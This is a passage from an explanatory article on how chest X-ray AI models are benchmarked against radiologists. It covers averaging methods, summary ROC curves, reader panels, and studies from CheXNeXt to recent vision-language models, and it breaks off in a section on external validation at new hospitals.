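Studies usually average over findings as well as readers, which can change the benchmark even when the radiologists' answers stay the same. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar and colleagues report the MCC of the three CheXpert benchmark radiologists for five findings, with an average of 0.568. The plain mean of the five values is 0.530. The same discrepancy appears for their eight models and, to a lesser extent, for the NIH images.

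| Images and readers | Effusion | Edema | Atelectasis | Consolidation | Cardiomegaly | Plain mean | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, radiologists | 0.671 | 0.507 | 0.548 | 0.359 | 0.566 | 0.530 | 0.568 |
| CheXpert, models | 0.621 | 0.550 | 0.587 | 0.336 | 0.643 | 0.547 | 0.570 |
| NIH, radiologists | 0.642 | 0.618 | 0.469 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.535 | 0.537 |
| NIH, models | 0.673 | 0.662 | 0.529 | 0.551 | 0.517 | 0.586 | 0.578 |

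Rajpurkar and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the average, but the 0.568 is probably a single MCC from a table that pools the answers for all five findings. On CheXpert, the same models' five AUCs run from 0.885 to 0.960, but the published average is 0.871, which no weighted mean of the five can produce. Pooling the scores for all five findings into one AUC can produce it, because one patient's consolidation score is then ranked against another patient's effusion score, although 0.3 may be high for one finding and low for the other. Another possible explanation is that the average covers findings beyond the five.

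A plain mean gives every finding equal weight, including consolidation, on which the radiologists did worst. A pooled score gives more weight to common findings. The choice affects how performance seems to change from one hospital to another. The radiologists' MCC was 0.031 lower at the NIH than at Stanford by the published averages, but about the same at both by the plain means. The choice also affects the models' lead over the radiologists at Stanford, which is 0.002 by the published averages and 0.017 by the plain means.

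Tiu and colleagues used the same three radiologists and report their plain mean MCC, 0.530. CheXzero's MCC of 0.523 is almost equal to this, but would look clearly worse next to 0.568.

Their table also misprints the radiologists' MCC for pleural effusion as 0.548 (confidence interval 0.496 to 0.606), repeating the figures for atelectasis. The correct value is almost certainly the 0.671 in *CheXternal*. The mean comes to 0.530 only with 0.671, and would be 0.506 with 0.548. The table reports that CheXzero, at 0.628, scored about 0.04 below the radiologists on effusion, which also fits 0.671. The misprinted value would make the model appear to beat the radiologists on effusion by 0.08.

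### Averaged ROC curves from graded scores

Researchers can separate skill from threshold by asking radiologists to rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no. Each confidence level then serves as a threshold, which gives every radiologist an ROC curve, and researchers can average the curves or the areas under them. The average estimates a typical radiologist's skill without depending on the threshold each one would choose.

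Chen et al. recommend averaging readers' curves with methods that preserve area, meaning that the area under the average curve equals the average of the readers' AUCs. A common shortcut, averaging the parameters that describe each reader's bell curves, generally does not preserve area. Suppose one reader has an AUC of 0.75 and another 0.95, for a mean of 0.85. If both readers' curves are binormal with bell curves of equal width, averaging the distances between the peaks gives a curve with an AUC of 0.88. Averaging the readers' sensitivities at each specificity would give 0.85.

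A more basic objection is that radiologists rarely grade their confidence at work, except in mammography, where the normal report includes a five-point score. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed how such studies collected and analysed their data. According to Oakden-Rayner's account of the review, all 51 studies used confidence scores, including 31 on tasks where radiologists do not normally give them. He also cites research showing that readers' scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, which makes them close to yes-or-no answers, and often have little to do with how subtle the abnormality is. A curve from such scores may describe how radiologists behave in an experiment better than how they work in a hospital.

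### Summary ROC curves from yes-or-no answers

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose a way to get an ROC curve for a group of radiologists without confidence scores. Medical researchers already use meta-analysis to combine studies of a diagnostic test, treating each study as a point and fitting a summary ROC curve to the points. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer apply the same method, treating each radiologist as a point.

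The standard calculation has three steps.

1. Convert each reader's sensitivity and false alarm rate into odds, and take the logarithm. The lenient radiologist's sensitivity of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, and the false alarm rate of 0.40 is odds of 0.67 to 1.
2. Treat the pairs of log-odds as a sample from a two-dimensional normal distribution, and estimate its two means, its two variances and the covariance. The calculation allows for the fact that each reader saw a limited number of cases.
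3. Draw a line through the distribution and convert it back into sensitivities and specificities, where it becomes a curve.

With only the two radiologists in the example, the line joins their points. Each radiologist's odds of flagging a patient with the finding are 28.5 times their odds of flagging a patient without it (for the strict radiologist, 1.5 divided by 0.053). The summary curve therefore joins all the points where this ratio is 28.5. It has an AUC of 0.91 and passes through a sensitivity and specificity of 0.84, close to the 0.83 that a reader of this skill would reach. At the average point, both were 0.775.

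### Two re-analyses

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used summary curves to re-analyse published comparisons, including a 2017 study by Esteva and colleagues that compared a skin cancer classifier with dermatologists. The dermatologists' summary curve had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the model. Using the dermatologists' average point instead, as the original study did, puts the model ahead. That point lay near the lower edge of the confidence band around the summary curve, and only four dermatologists were below the band.

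Another re-analysis concerned CheXNet, a neural network that detects pneumonia. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 images from ChestX-ray14 and reported that it outperformed practising radiologists. The four had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and one was a chest specialist. The radiologists' summary curve has an AUC of 0.73 (confidence interval 0.66 to 0.83), while Oakden-Rayner and Palmer give 0.77 for the model.

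The 0.77 may not be a fair figure for the comparison. It matches the 0.768 that the CheXNet paper reports for pneumonia on a much larger set of ChestX-ray14 images, with labels derived from radiology reports. If Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used that figure, they compared the radiologists and the model on different images and against different reference standards. On the 420 images, one version of the paper reports an AUC of 0.828 for the model, and AuntMinnie's *Can AI diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists?* reports 0.788 from an early version. All three values fall within the radiologists' interval, though 0.828 only just does.

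Averaging did not create CheXNet's lead, since each of the four radiologists' points also lay below the model's curve. But the summary curve shows more uncertainty about the radiologists' performance. At the average radiologist's specificity, its confidence band runs from a sensitivity of about 0.3 to about 0.7. The CheXNet paper gives the radiologists a mean F1 of 0.387, with an interval of only 0.33 to 0.44. F1 and sensitivity are different measures, but four radiologists are too few to support such a narrow interval for radiologists in general. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026) still cites the result as 0.435 for CheXNet against 0.387 for the radiologists.

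### Fixed or random effects

The wide band around the CheXNet radiologists comes partly from the choice between a fixed-effects and a random-effects model for the summary curve. A fixed-effects model assumes that all the readers share one true curve and differ from it only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that skill varies slightly between readers, and estimates both the average and the spread. Its interval is usually wider because it accounts for the possibility that another four radiologists would have been better or worse.

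Random effects suit a benchmark better because it is supposed to represent radiologists beyond the few who took part. *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives a similar reason for the diagnostic test models recommended by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. These models account for chance within each study and for unexplained differences between studies, which the older and simpler method of Moses and Littenberg did not do properly.

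Random-effects models need more data, because they have to estimate five parameters and a panel of four radiologists provides only eight numbers, a sensitivity and a false alarm rate each. Tzeng and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of five and ten studies and found that the usual statistical criterion did not reliably pick a suitable model from 50 candidates. They proposed a better criterion for small samples, but most chest X-ray panels have five radiologists or fewer, and five was the smallest size they tested.

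### Objections to summary curves

A more serious problem remains even with many readers. *Multivariate random effects meta-analysis of diagnostic tests with multiple thresholds* (Hamza, Arends and colleagues, 2009) shows that researchers can draw five different lines through the same distribution of points, each giving a different summary curve. One line predicts sensitivity from the false alarm rate, another predicts the false alarm rate from sensitivity, and the other three are compromises between them.

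The curves can be far apart. Suppose a group of readers is centred on a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, the log-odds of each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the log-odds of sensitivity and of a false alarm is 0.5. At a specificity of 0.95, the curve that predicts sensitivity from the false alarm rate gives a sensitivity of 0.65. The curve that predicts the false alarm rate from sensitivity gives a sensitivity of 0.15, and the three compromise curves all give 0.46.

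Which line is right depends on how readers choose their thresholds. Predicting sensitivity from the false alarm rate gives a true average curve only if a reader's false alarm rate is unrelated to skill. The two might be related, because a less skilled radiologist who worries about missing disease might flag more patients to compensate. With one point per reader, a low point could come from an unskilled reader or from an unusual threshold, and the data can't show which. Hamza and colleagues conclude that a summary curve from such data is a true average curve only under an untestable assumption.

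They also show a solution, which is to collect points at two or more thresholds from each reader so that the slope of the curves can be estimated from the data. The four-level grades from CheXpert's radiologists would be enough for this. Using these grades would bring back some of the problems of confidence scores, although levels such as "uncertain likely" are closer to how radiologists hedge in reports than a 100-point scale is.

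Reporting a full AUC for a group of radiologists also requires extending the curve to thresholds that none of them used. *Meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies in mental health* avoids this by drawing the curve only over the range of specificities in the data and giving the sensitivity at a fixed point, such as the median specificity. In a reader study, the same approach would compare the model and the radiologists only within the range of specificities where radiologists work. Part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.94 for the dermatologists could lie outside that range.

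Oakden-Rayner cautions that summary curves still underestimate performance somewhat in simulations. He also notes that the readers in a comparison with AI usually all read the same images, whereas each study in a meta-analysis has its own patients. If those images happen to be easy, every reader scores higher, and the fitted curve understates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases.

*Human Versus Machine* rejects human curves, arguing that a hospital can set a model's threshold anywhere, while a radiologist has one working threshold, shaped by experience and by the consequences of errors. It recommends keeping every radiologist as a separate point and working out whose errors do the least harm overall, given the prevalence of the disease and how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Its worked example compares two models and 15 specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease.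 One of the models is best for screening the population if both kinds of error are equally bad. One of the specialists is best for patients referred after screening, where the disease is more common and the example treats a false alarm as five times as bad as a miss.

If 20 in 100 patients have the finding, the method's choice between the model and the two radiologists above depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the strict radiologist does best, with 12 errors compared with about 14 for the model at its best threshold. If a miss is four times as bad, the model beats both radiologists, although a radiologist as skilled as these two with a middle threshold would beat the model. If a miss is ten times as bad, the lenient radiologist does best. The method compares only the available readers and does not estimate what radiologists in general could do.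 *Human Versus Machine* also leaves open how to allow for chance, which matters when the best of 15 specialists ranked first through luck.

### Scoring each reader against the others

All these methods need a reference standard. When no separate panel exists to set it, researchers can score each reader against the others.

An early version of the CheXNet paper scored each of the four radiologists against the majority vote of the other three, and scored the model against the majority vote of each possible group of three. In the latest version, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist separately against the labels of the other three radiologists and the model, then averaged the resulting F1 scores. They scored the model the same way against the four radiologists.

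Both versions measure agreement with colleagues, so a radiologist who spots a pneumonia that the others miss loses points. Scores in the latest version are low partly because a single colleague's labels are a noisier standard than a majority vote.

Including the model's labels in the radiologists' standard makes their scores harder to interpret, but its effect can be removed. F1 is the same whichever of two readers counts as correct, since swapping them only swaps false positives and false negatives. The model's score of 0.435 is therefore its average agreement with the four radiologists, while each radiologist's score averages agreement with three colleagues and with the model. For the radiologists' mean to be 0.387, their average agreement with one another must have been about 0.371. On average, CheXNet thus agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with each other. A model can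 do this by learning the most common opinion, without being better at detecting pneumonia.

Researchers could run the same analysis on a much larger scale using the three reads of each VinDr-CXR training image. Scoring each reader against each of the other two separately, as in the latest CheXNet analysis, would keep every image. Scoring a reader only on images where the other two agree would remove many of the hard cases and make that reader look better.

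The VinDr-CXR reads may also agree more than independent reads would. *Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) counts 10,606 training images as normal and 4,394 on which at least one radiologist marked an abnormality. The normal images make up 70.7% of the set, the same share that the majority of the three readers called clear. If one reader had often marked an abnormality on an image that the other two called clear, the majority's share would be larger. Such splits therefore seem to be almost absent, although experienced radiologists disagree in this way in most studies. Image selection or a labelling step may have removed them. Any specificity for "no finding" calculated from these reads would then be too high.

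### The panel's vote

Researchers can also combine the benchmark radiologists' answers into a majority vote and score the vote as if it came from one reader. This estimates the panel's performance as a team, which is usually better than that of its average member.

Part of the gain comes from evening out thresholds. Suppose a third, equally skilled radiologist joins the lenient and strict ones, with a threshold between theirs. If all three see the same evidence in every image and differ only in their thresholds, the majority always agrees with the middle radiologist, so the panel's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.83. Averaging the three radiologists' sensitivities and specificities gives only 0.79 for each. *Statistical evaluation of reader variability in assessing the diagnostic performance*, a study in which five readers graded scans for cancer, notes that setting a threshold on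 the median of the readers' grades gives the same answers as a majority vote.

The rest of the gain comes from individual mistakes cancelling out. If the three radiologists' errors were independent, the panel would reach 0.91 for both sensitivity and specificity. Real panels should score between 0.83 and 0.91, because radiologists tend to miss the same faint effusions.

Metz et al. model this by splitting the variation in readers' judgements into differences between cases, between readers and between repeated readings by the same reader. Averaging over more readers reduces the last two, but doesn't help with a case that looks misleading to everyone. Metz et al. tested the predictions with simulations and with mammograms read by five radiologists, and found similar gains from averaging confidence ratings. For example, if half of the variation came from the cases and half from the readers,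 averaging the judgements of three radiologists who each have an AUC of 0.91 would give an AUC of 0.95, and no number of radiologists could raise it above 0.97.

A model can outperform every radiologist on a panel and still do worse than the panel's combined read, as the CheXpert model did on some findings. The better benchmark depends on what the model would replace. Vutukuri and colleagues say that having a second radiologist read each X-ray catches more disease but is often impractical. For most hospitals, then, the realistic alternative to a model is one radiologist.

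## How have models scored against radiologists on the same cases?

Between 2018 and 2022, three studies by overlapping teams at Stanford reported that a chest X-ray model performed about as well as board-certified radiologists. In all three, the radiologists read the images without the patient's history or earlier X-rays. Later studies compared models with the reports radiologists write at work, or tested newer models that answer questions about an image. Radiologists did better in most of the later studies.

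### CheXNeXt (2018)

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a neural network, CheXNeXt, to detect 14 findings on X-rays from the NIH. They compared it with nine radiologists, including three residents, on the enriched set of 420 NIH images. Three chest specialists served as the reference panel. Because the nine readers answered only yes or no, the team fitted a smooth curve (a kind of summary ROC curve) to their operating points and compared the area under it with the model's AUC.

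CheXNeXt did better than the radiologists on one finding and worse on three. The differences on the other ten were not statistically significant. The table shows nine of the 14 findings.

| Finding | Radiologists' AUC | CheXNeXt's AUC | Difference (99.6% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.053 (0.003 to 0.101) |
| Consolidation | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.052 (−0.001 to 0.101) |
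| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | 0.028 (−0.087 to 0.125) |
| Edema | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.015 (−0.038 to 0.060) |
| Pleural effusion | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.000 (−0.042 to 0.040) |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.888 | 0.831 | −0.057 (−0.113 to −0.007) |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.897 | 0.806 | −0.091 (−0.198 to 0.016) |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | −0.133 (−0.236 to −0.055) |
| Emphysema (damaged, over-inflated lungs) | 0.911 | 0.704 | −0.208 (−0.508 to −0.003) |

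The intervals are wider than the usual 95% intervals because the team tested 14 findings at once and wanted to limit false positives. A large gap can therefore count as "no difference", as the model's 0.091 deficit on fibrosis did. Its lead on consolidation also counted as no difference, although it was almost the same as its lead on atelectasis, which counted as a difference. Only a few findings, such as pleural effusion, have intervals narrow enough to suggest that the model and the radiologists were about equally good.

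The three findings on which the radiologists did better than the model were all rare in its training data. Rajpurkar and colleagues add that emphysema changes both lungs symmetrically, which may be harder for a network to recognise than a local abnormality.

The researchers also compared yes-or-no answers, with the model's thresholds set on separate images. The model caught 75% of masses and the board-certified radiologists caught 50%, at similar specificity (91.1% and 93.3%). However, the radiologists had often seen the abnormality and called it a nodule, the term for a smaller lump. When the researchers merged the two labels, the model's sensitivity was 72.3% and the radiologists' was 66.7%, so most of the model's lead on masses came from this difference in labeling.

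The paper also gives an accuracy comparison that is hard to believe, so its AUCs are a better guide. Averaged over all 14 findings, the model reportedly agreed with the reference standard on 82.8% of labels and the board-certified radiologists on only 67.5%. Based on the sensitivity and specificity the paper gives for four findings, the radiologists must have been right about 85% of the time on those. To average 67.5% overall, they would have had to be right only about 60% of the time on the other ten, including hiatal hernia, where their AUC was 0.985.

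### The CheXpert model (2019)

Irvin and colleagues tested their model on 500 randomly chosen Stanford studies. Five radiologists set the reference labels, and three others were compared with the model. The model's AUC was 0.97 for pleural effusion, 0.85 for atelectasis and at least 0.90 for cardiomegaly, edema and consolidation. Its ROC curve lay above all three radiologists' points for cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion, and above two of the three for consolidation. All three radiologists did better than the model on atelectasis. Their majority vote beat the model even on the three findings where it had beaten each of them individually.

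The team chose the version of the model that agreed best with the validation set's labels, which three of the five panel members had made. How much this favoured the model depends on how much the candidate versions differed.

For each finding, the team compared five ways of handling uncertain training labels and kept the one with the best validation AUC. The five methods' AUCs ranged from 0.928 to 0.936 for pleural effusion, 0.928 to 0.941 for edema, 0.828 to 0.854 for cardiomegaly, 0.899 to 0.939 for consolidation and 0.811 to 0.858 for atelectasis. The model beat all three radiologists on the first three findings, where the choice of method made the least difference, and lost to all three on atelectasis, where it made the most. The team also used the validation set to choose which saved copies of the network to combine, and the paper does not show how much that helped. The overlap probably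 gave the model a small advantage, but it is unlikely to explain the three wins.

Irvin and colleagues also scored the original hospital reports against the same panel, using the labels their software had extracted. The radiologists who wrote those reports would normally have had the patient's history and earlier X-rays. Even when the team settled every uncertain label in the reports' favour, the reports' points lay on or below the model's curve for every finding except atelectasis. This does not show that history is useless, because reports leave out findings the writer considers unimportant. The panel also judged the images without any history, so knowing it could lead a radiologist to write a report that disagrees with the panel.

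### CheXzero (2022)

Tiu and colleagues tested CheXzero on the same 500 studies, with the same reference panel and three benchmark radiologists. Unlike the two earlier models, it was trained on another hospital's images. Its mean MCC was 0.523, compared with 0.530 for the radiologists. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.043 to 0.034, so a large gap in either direction is unlikely. The mean F1 scores were also close, at 0.606 for the model and 0.619 for the radiologists.

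The result depended on combining several versions of the model. The best single version had a mean MCC of 0.473, clearly below the radiologists. Tiu and colleagues reached 0.523 by averaging the outputs of the ten best versions, so the study compared ten combined networks with individual radiologists.

The overlap between the validation readers and the reference panel matters more for CheXzero than for the CheXpert study, because CheXzero's thresholds came from the validation set and so reflect how readily that set's three readers mark each finding. In the CheXpert study, Irvin and colleagues compared whole curves, which need no threshold.

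CheXzero had a higher F1 than the radiologists on cardiomegaly (by 0.065) and a lower one on atelectasis (by 0.045). The CheXpert model showed the same pattern, but CheXNeXt did better than radiologists on atelectasis and worse on cardiomegaly. The CheXzero and CheXpert results are not independent, since they share cases and readers. In *CheXternal*, eight models on average scored slightly higher than the same radiologists on atelectasis. A model's advantage on a finding seems to depend on the particular model, panel and readers, and not only on how hard the finding is for a computer.

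Tiu and colleagues compared CheXzero with radiologists only on images from Stanford, although they wrote that it was comparable to radiologists and to conventionally trained models on test sets from two countries. In the second country, Spain, they tested it on 39,053 PadChest images and compared it only with another model. Its AUC on those images was 0.958 for pleural effusion, 0.961 for edema and 0.798 for atelectasis.

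### Commercial tools against radiologists at work (2023)

Louis Plesner and his colleagues compared four commercial AI tools with radiologists on chest X-rays from 2,040 adults at four Danish hospitals. They included consecutive patients rather than picking out interesting cases, and the median age was 72. According to RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), 669 of the patients (32.8%) had at least one of three target findings: airspace disease (such as pneumonia or edema), pneumothorax and pleural effusion.

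The benchmark used reports that 72 radiologists had already written in the course of their work. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They could see all of each patient's earlier and later scans.

AI tools missed about as many findings on chest X-rays as radiologists did, but reported more false positives. Healio's *AI tools result in more false-positive findings on chest X-rays vs. radiologists* (2023) gives the rates.

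| Finding | Patients with it | AI tools' sensitivity | AI tools' false alarm rate | Radiologists' false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease | 393 | 72–91% | 13.7–36.9% | 11.6% |
| Pneumothorax | 78 | 63–90% | 1.1–2.4% (one tool 0.4%) | 0.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 365 | 62–95% | 7.7–16.4% | 4.2% |

Among the 1,647 patients without airspace disease, the radiologists' reports contained about 190 false alarms, while the tools raised between about 225 and 610. For pneumothorax, a false-positive rate of 2.4% means about 47 false alarms, compared with about four for the radiologists. Radiologists were correct 96% of the time when they reported a pneumothorax, compared with 56% to 86% for the tools.

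The tools ran at the thresholds their manufacturers had set. The tools and the reports missed similar amounts of disease, so the gap in false alarms probably reflects differences in skill and information, not just the choice of threshold.

False alarms were more common in complicated cases. For airspace disease, the tools' specificity was 85–96% on X-rays with no more than one finding, and 27–69% on those with four or more. All four tools mistook one patient's lung scarring for airspace disease, another's skin fold for a pneumothorax, and a third's long-standing change at the edge of the lung for an effusion. The radiologists' reports were right about all three. These examples were chosen to illustrate the tools' errors, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

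Plesner attributed the radiologists' advantage to their access to the patient's history and earlier scans, while the tools had only one examination. The reference standard probably added to this advantage, because the reference panel could also look at earlier scans. An old scar, for example, is easier to recognise with last year's X-ray beside it.

According to Healio, an editorial published with the study criticised it for not separating the radiologists by experience. The results therefore describe the hospitals' usual mix of readers and can't be compared directly with a benchmark made up of specialists.

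### AI-written reports (2025)

In 2023, Plesner told RSNA that no AI system yet combined the image with the patient's history and earlier scans. MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic in the United States, does part of this by using earlier X-rays as well as the current one to draft a whole report. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was developed on 2.4 million Mayo Clinic studies.

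To test the AI, nine radiologists reviewed the original report and the AI's draft for 600 Mayo Clinic studies, without knowing which was which. Half of the studies had the mix of lines and tubes expected in practice. Every study in the other half showed at least one line or tube, and the researchers deliberately included rarer types and positions. Three radiologists rated each report as containing a critical error, containing only minor errors, or acceptable as it stood. The analysis covers the 561 studies with three valid ratings.

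| | Original reports | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Acceptable without changes | 84.6% | 79.3% |
| Something left out | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence needing correction | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Sentences without errors | 97.7% | 97.4% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The gap in critical errors amounts to one extra faulty report in about every 62. The two have almost the same share of correct sentences, but this measure can hide differences because most sentences in a chest X-ray report describe something normal or routine. It also doesn't count omissions, which were the model's main weakness.

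An earlier version of *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* described the rates of critical errors in the AI's and radiologists' reports as "comparable". The later version gives the same rates, 4.6% for the AI and 3.0% for the radiologists, but describes the AI's as slightly higher.

This design has no separate reference standard, because the reviewers themselves decide what counts as an error. They were strict with human work too, wanting changes to about 15% of their colleagues' reports. The study also doesn't show how MAIRA-X would perform outside the Mayo Clinic, where it learned the local style of reporting.

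### Models that answer questions

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in words. Researchers can test them with questions that have a right answer.

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 American chest X-ray studies. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiology reports, without seeing the images, and radiologists checked samples. Most questions are about which finding is present or absent, and others are about a finding's location, size or likely cause.

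Three radiology residents answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, scored 83.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, scored 77.8%, about the same as the best resident. Pal and colleagues described this as the first time that AI had consistently surpassed expert readers of chest X-rays.

That claim is too strong. Residents are still in training, and no board-certified radiologist took part. The percentages fit 198 questions, not 200. On that count, MedGemma answered 166 correctly and the best resident 153. If the two sets of answers were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The gap to the other two residents is too large to explain by chance. The correct answers also came from reports, so the questions partly test whether a reader can predict what the original radiologist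 wrote.

A more basic difficulty is that a model can sometimes guess the answer from the question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, published in June 2026, tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a finding was present. Two were language models that received only the question. One, a text-only version of MedGemma, got 55.3% right, outscoring two of the five vision-language models that received the X-ray. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes.

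To find out which systems were using the image, the researchers took the questions each had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. A system that reads the image well should change its answer. Three of the vision-language models and an image-only model changed between 48% and 60% of their answers, so about half of their answers were wrong after the swap. A fourth vision-language model, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to everything. The fifth changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed.

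Two board-certified radiologists then read 200 of the cases, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems that used the image detected 73% to 95% of the findings, close to the radiologists' 86% and 90%. But they reported findings in 40% to 49% of the X-rays that had none, compared with 14% and 26% for the radiologists. As in Denmark, the radiologists were better mainly at recognising when a finding was absent.

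The same paper used a second set of 80 cases in which every X-ray had the finding in question, so a model could score well without interpreting the images. Three board-certified radiologists scored 81%, 74% and 59%. LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering yes every time, and the text-only MedGemma, which was given no X-rays, scored 84%.

All of these systems are small compared with the leading general-purpose models, for which comparisons with radiologists are harder to find. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored roughly 10 to 40 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on several tests that combine images with patient information, including two sets of mammograms. These gains don't show how far either model is from a radiologist.

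*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,100 chest X-rays, with answers that six medical experts had checked. The models did reasonably well at detecting whether an abnormality was present, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to judge whether an outline fitted the abnormality, correct the outline, or describe the abnormality's location and severity. Medical models were almost no better than general ones. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since, so these results may understate what the best current systems can do.

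### What separates the wins from the losses?

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to credit any single one for the result.

| Model | Cases | What the human readers had | Basis of the reference standard | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNeXt | 420, enriched with rare findings | Frontal image only | Same image | Better on 1 of 14 findings, worse on 3 |
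| CheXpert model | 500, random sample | Current X-rays only | Same images | Better than each radiologist on 3 of 5 findings |
| CheXzero | The same 500 | Current X-rays only | Same images | About level |
| Four commercial tools | 2,040, consecutive | History and earlier scans | Earlier and later scans as well | Similar misses, more false alarms |
| MAIRA-X | 561, half chosen for lines and tubes | Usual clinical information | Reviewers' ratings | More critical errors and omissions |
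| MedGemma | About 200, random sample | Image and question (residents) | Original report | Better than three residents |
| Open vision-language models | 200, half with the finding | Image and question | Radiologists' markings and report labels | Worse than both radiologists |

Model performance here depends more on which cases without the finding are in the test than on whether the test set is enriched. A healthy young patient's X-ray is easy to clear, but an elderly patient's X-ray with scarring, a tube and an enlarged heart gives a model many chances to report something that isn't there. The Danish tools' specificity shows how large this effect can be within one study. Critics often blame enrichment for results that favour AI, but the CheXpert model did well on a random sample, and the vision-language models did badly on a set in which half of the cases had the finding.

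CheXNeXt and the CheXpert model both had to detect several findings on the same image, so they do not fit RSNA's suggestion that earlier studies had mostly used easy cases with a single disease. Many of the Stanford patients were also seriously ill. The CheXpert model may have performed well on them because it was trained on tens of thousands of similar patients at the same hospital. CheXNeXt and MAIRA-X had the same advantage, whereas the Danish researchers tested finished products on their own hospitals' patients.

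**History and earlier images.** In the three early studies, radiologists worked without information they normally use, and the models did well. In Denmark, the radiologists had this information and did better than the tools. This is consistent with Plesner's explanation, but missing history cannot fully explain the differing results, because the two radiologists in the vision-language study had only the image and the question and still beat every system.

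When radiologists get extra information, such as earlier X-rays, the panel that sets the reference standard needs it too. Otherwise, the information could make the radiologists look worse. Suppose a patient has a blunted angle at the bottom of one lung that looks like a small effusion but has been there for ten years. A radiologist with the old X-rays will correctly call it a scar, but a panel that sees only the new image may call it an effusion and mark the radiologist wrong. In the Danish study, both the radiologists and the panel had earlier scans, which makes it the fairest test of radiologists as they actually work. The AI tools did not have those scans, so the study does not fairly compare how well a model and a radiologist read the same image.

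The models were compared with readers ranging from trainees to a majority vote of board-certified radiologists. The readers MedGemma outperformed were residents. The CheXpert model outperformed three radiologists individually on some findings but did worse than their combined vote on the same images.

The missing information and the choice of readers probably explain much of the difference between the early studies and the Danish one, but no study here had the same radiologists read the same cases with and without history. Comparisons within a single study are stronger evidence. They show that models lose specificity on more complicated X-rays, that a model that ignores the image can outscore radiologists on a test without negative cases, and that a disagreement over terminology can look like a difference in skill.

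## What happens to a model's accuracy at a new hospital or in a new country?

The CheXNeXt, CheXpert and MAIRA-X studies all tested their models on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied the training images. A hospital elsewhere has different scanners and patients, and its radiologists may use the same terms differently. Researchers measure how well a model works in a new setting through external validation, which means testing it, unchanged, on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. Accuracy usually falls, but a hospital can reverse some kinds of loss by changing a single number, the model's decision threshold.

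### Three kinds of change

Hospitals use different machines, image-processing software and views, and their patients differ in age and in how ill they are. These differences can affect how well a model distinguishes patients with a finding from patients without it. The AUC can then fall, or rise if the new patients are easier to classify. The differences can also push all the scores up or down together, which leaves the AUC unchanged but changes the sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold.

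Prevalence can change. As in the earlier example, where it fell from 20% to 5%, this alone moves positive predictive value but not the AUC, sensitivity or specificity. The old threshold may still become a poor choice. If the scores were accurate probabilities at the first hospital, Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the finding at the new hospital / odds of the finding at the old one)

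A prevalence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 5% to odds of 0.053. A patient with a score of 0.5 (odds of 1) therefore has odds of 0.053/0.25 = 0.21 at the new hospital, or a probability of 0.17. To flag only patients who are more likely than not to have an effusion, the new hospital would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.83.

The meaning of the labels can also change (label-definition shift). One hospital may count a slightly enlarged heart as cardiomegaly and another may not. The model gives the same image the same score at both, but a different answer counts as correct, so every measure of its accuracy can change.

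| What changes | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images or patients | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Prevalence alone | Stays the same | Rises and falls with prevalence | Stay the same, but a different threshold may suit the hospital better |
| Meaning of the labels | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |

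### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by their scores. A model can lose accuracy because its ranking gets worse or because its threshold is in the wrong place, and these two problems can look alike.

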